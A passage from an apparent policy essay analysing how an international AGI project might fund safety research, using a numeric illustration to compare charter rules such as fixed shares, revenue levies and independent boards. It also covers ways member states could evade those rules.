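
Under the draft treaty, major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include which laboratory gets the contract, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but not how to divide the budget. The United States could therefore set the share spent on safety alone. This fits the approach in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which gives other countries influence over a small number of decisions and lets the United States run the project day to day.

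A state's vote would depend partly on how much of the project it owns. In the illustration, a state with a fifth of the equity gets 0.32 from a unit spent on capability and 0.1 from a unit spent on safety, but a state with less than 6.25% gets more from safety. With Forethought's equity shares, the United States would get 0.83 from a unit of capability, and the other founders would get an average of 0.03. The smaller founders would vote for safety research, and the United States would outvote them.

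But a large economy probably has more to lose from an AI disaster than a small one. Bostrom puts the American share of world GDP at 26%. If states benefited from safety research in proportion to GDP, the United States would receive about 1.3 of the 5 in benefits from each unit, more than the 0.83 it would get from capability. It would then vote for safety research out of self-interest, like Big Atlantis with its army. The danger the United States sees to itself could matter more than any voting rule.

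Adding the safety share to the list of major decisions would prevent the United States from cutting it alone. It would also let the United States block an increase, so the share that members agreed on at the start would matter a great deal.

Bostrom's model could spread ownership much more widely, and small shareholders in the illustration prefer safety. But his example separates profits from votes. Some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000. The shares with the most votes go to founders or other key parties, so small investors might own much of the company but have little control over it.

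He also suggests that a company might provide some public goods, such as free tools or contributions to scientific research, to avoid popular resentment. This motive may not lead to much safety research, since a free AI assistant would probably win more goodwill than a paper on interpretability.

#### Safety requirements without a budget

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium that would advance capability only once safety research allowed it. The consortium would try to build provably safe systems that matched existing models, and would stop building if it couldn't. If members enforced this rule, safety research would get whatever funding it needed, possibly the whole budget. In the illustration, though, members would leave if the safety share rose above 40%, even if building AGI elsewhere were banned. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium to start with narrow scientific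 systems, such as those for medical research, whose benefits might keep members paying while they wait.

Outsiders might not learn much from the project's safety research, in which case a high safety share would do little for other countries. The consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from its own member countries, because a method for building safer systems could also make existing ones more powerful. Forethought's draft treaty gives the organisation ownership of the intellectual property it produces and does not require it to publish safety findings.

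Belfield's partnership would test its models thoroughly, but testing only identifies problems, and members would still have to decide how much to spend on fixing them. Belfield argues that a company can ignore risks to others that a national or allied project would have to take into account. The illustration only partly supports this. Its five member states count 0.5 of the 5 that a unit of safety research is worth, which is probably more than a company would count but still only a tenth.

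Members of a separate safety body would know what they were paying for. The body would have no frontier products to improve, so it would have less reason to divert the money. But a unit of its research costs 1 and returns only 0.5 to the five members, which brings back the original public-good problem. Merging the body with a capability project could raise more money, but would make it harder to see how much went to safety.

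All of these proposals are early sketches, and Forethought describes its note as work in progress. Negotiators could still add the missing budgets, but without them a state comparing the proposals cannot yet tell how much safety research any of them would produce.

### Charter rules and how to get around them

#### A fixed share

A treaty could set the safety share at 20%. Each of the five members in the illustration would then get 138, but only 128 if it left, so all of them would stay. Persuading them to sign would be harder, because each would get 160 with no safety research.

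Other countries may have enough leverage to insist that a share of the project's gains go to safety research. Forethought lists threats, such as withholding chipmaking equipment, that allies could use to get the United States to join an international project. Allies could use the same threats to obtain this share, and countries that the project asks to give up frontier training could demand it in return.

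Once the treaty was in force, the members would have a reason to relabel capability work as safety research. Together they would gain 1.1 from each relabelled unit, because they would get 1.6 from capability and lose 0.5 from safety. If the project relabelled half of its safety budget, each member would gain 11, while the fifty states would lose safety research worth 250.

The project could easily relabel reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research, since it makes models both safer and more useful. It could do the same with some of the capabilities that Forethought wants an international project to promote. Forecasting, for example, could help governments manage AI risks but would also sell well. To prevent this, the treaty could count only work that the project would not have done anyway to improve its products. Auditors would then have to judge what the project would have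 done without the rule, and its managers would know far more about that than the auditors.

Penalties would have to be large to deter relabelling. If auditors caught one relabelled unit in four and moved it back to safety research, the members would still gain from relabelling unless they were also fined more than 3.3 for each unit caught. It's hard to see who would collect such a fine from the United States.

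The project could also follow the definition but manipulate its internal prices. If it charged safety researchers twice as much for chips as capability researchers, and both groups spent all their money on chips, a 20% safety share of the budget would buy only 11% of the chips. Or members could move capability work to their national laboratories, so that safety research received 20% of a much smaller budget. Applying the rule to computing power and staff as well as money would prevent the price manipulation, but preventing the move to national laboratories would require a limit on work outside the project.

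#### A levy on revenue

A levy would direct a percentage of the project's earnings to safety research. It would grow with the project's success, and members might resent it less than an upfront payment. If all 500 went into capability and returned 800, a 10% levy would raise 80.

Members could avoid much of the levy by taking their returns in a form other than revenue. If they took half of the 800 as free use of the systems, the levy would raise only 40. The project could also sell access cheaply to companies in member states and let those companies earn the profit. A levy on computing use would be harder to avoid, but a hospital and an arms manufacturer would pay the same amount for the same computation.

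A more serious problem is that the levy raises money after customers have started using the systems, but some of the most important safety research has to happen before release. The levy could pay for research on the next generation of models, provided the current one was safe enough to sell. It also wouldn't necessarily benefit the whole world. As Bostrom notes, taxes on a company go mainly to the country where it is incorporated, so that country would have to agree to spend the money on research that others could use.

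#### Independent control

An independent board could hold the safety budget, employ its own researchers and control its own chips. People who wanted to ship products could then not take chips from safety teams before a launch. The board would also have less reason to relabel capability work as safety research, because it would not share in the earnings.

Members could weaken the board without cutting its budget. They could appoint directors who depended on their governments for their next job, delay researchers' access to new models, or raise salaries for capability work until the best safety researchers moved there. A charter could reduce these risks by giving the board access to each new model well before release and letting non-members choose some of its directors. Neither measure would guarantee good research, since a board with secure funding might support work that its researchers found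 interesting but developers never used.

#### Votes and payments for non-members

Non-members have the strongest interest in a high safety share. In the illustration, they receive 4.5 of the 5 that each unit is worth, and give up no capability. Forethought's plan would give some of them equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If non-members could vote on the budget, they would push the share up, but they would have to stop before it reached 26.7%, because a higher share would drive members out and reduce the safety research that non-members wanted.

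Members could respond by buying votes with cheap access to their AI systems. A small country might reasonably prefer a year of free computing to a small increase in research papers, especially if it expected other non-members to vote for safety anyway.

The five members together lose 1.1 when they move one unit to safety. The 45 non-members could compensate them by paying 2 in total, or about 0.04 each, and every state would gain. But each non-member would want the other 44 to pay. The members might also threaten to cut safety research to get non-members to pay for research the members already planned to fund.

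#### Money in return for results

The funders could release money only as the project published safety results. Belfield's partnership would suit this arrangement, since its members would decide every year or two whether to fund a larger computing cluster. They could refuse until they had seen the safety research from the previous stage. But a state that mainly wanted capability would delay its own systems by refusing, so its threat to refuse might not be believable. An outside body that held only the safety money would lose less by withholding it.

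Researchers could meet a publication target with a stream of minor papers. They could also choose safety tests on which larger models do better anyway. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in about half of the safety tests they examined. The project would also have a reason to hide evidence that its latest model was dangerous, though outsiders might need that evidence more than any other result. To avoid this, the rules would have to reward evidence of danger as readily as evidence of safety.

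It might be better to release the money once independent researchers have repeated the work or outside developers have adopted the method. This would also discourage a project from relabelling capability work as safety research, because to collect the money, the project would have to let its competitors use that work. But it would discourage real safety research that happens to improve capability too, since the project would have to give away a commercial advantage to collect the money.
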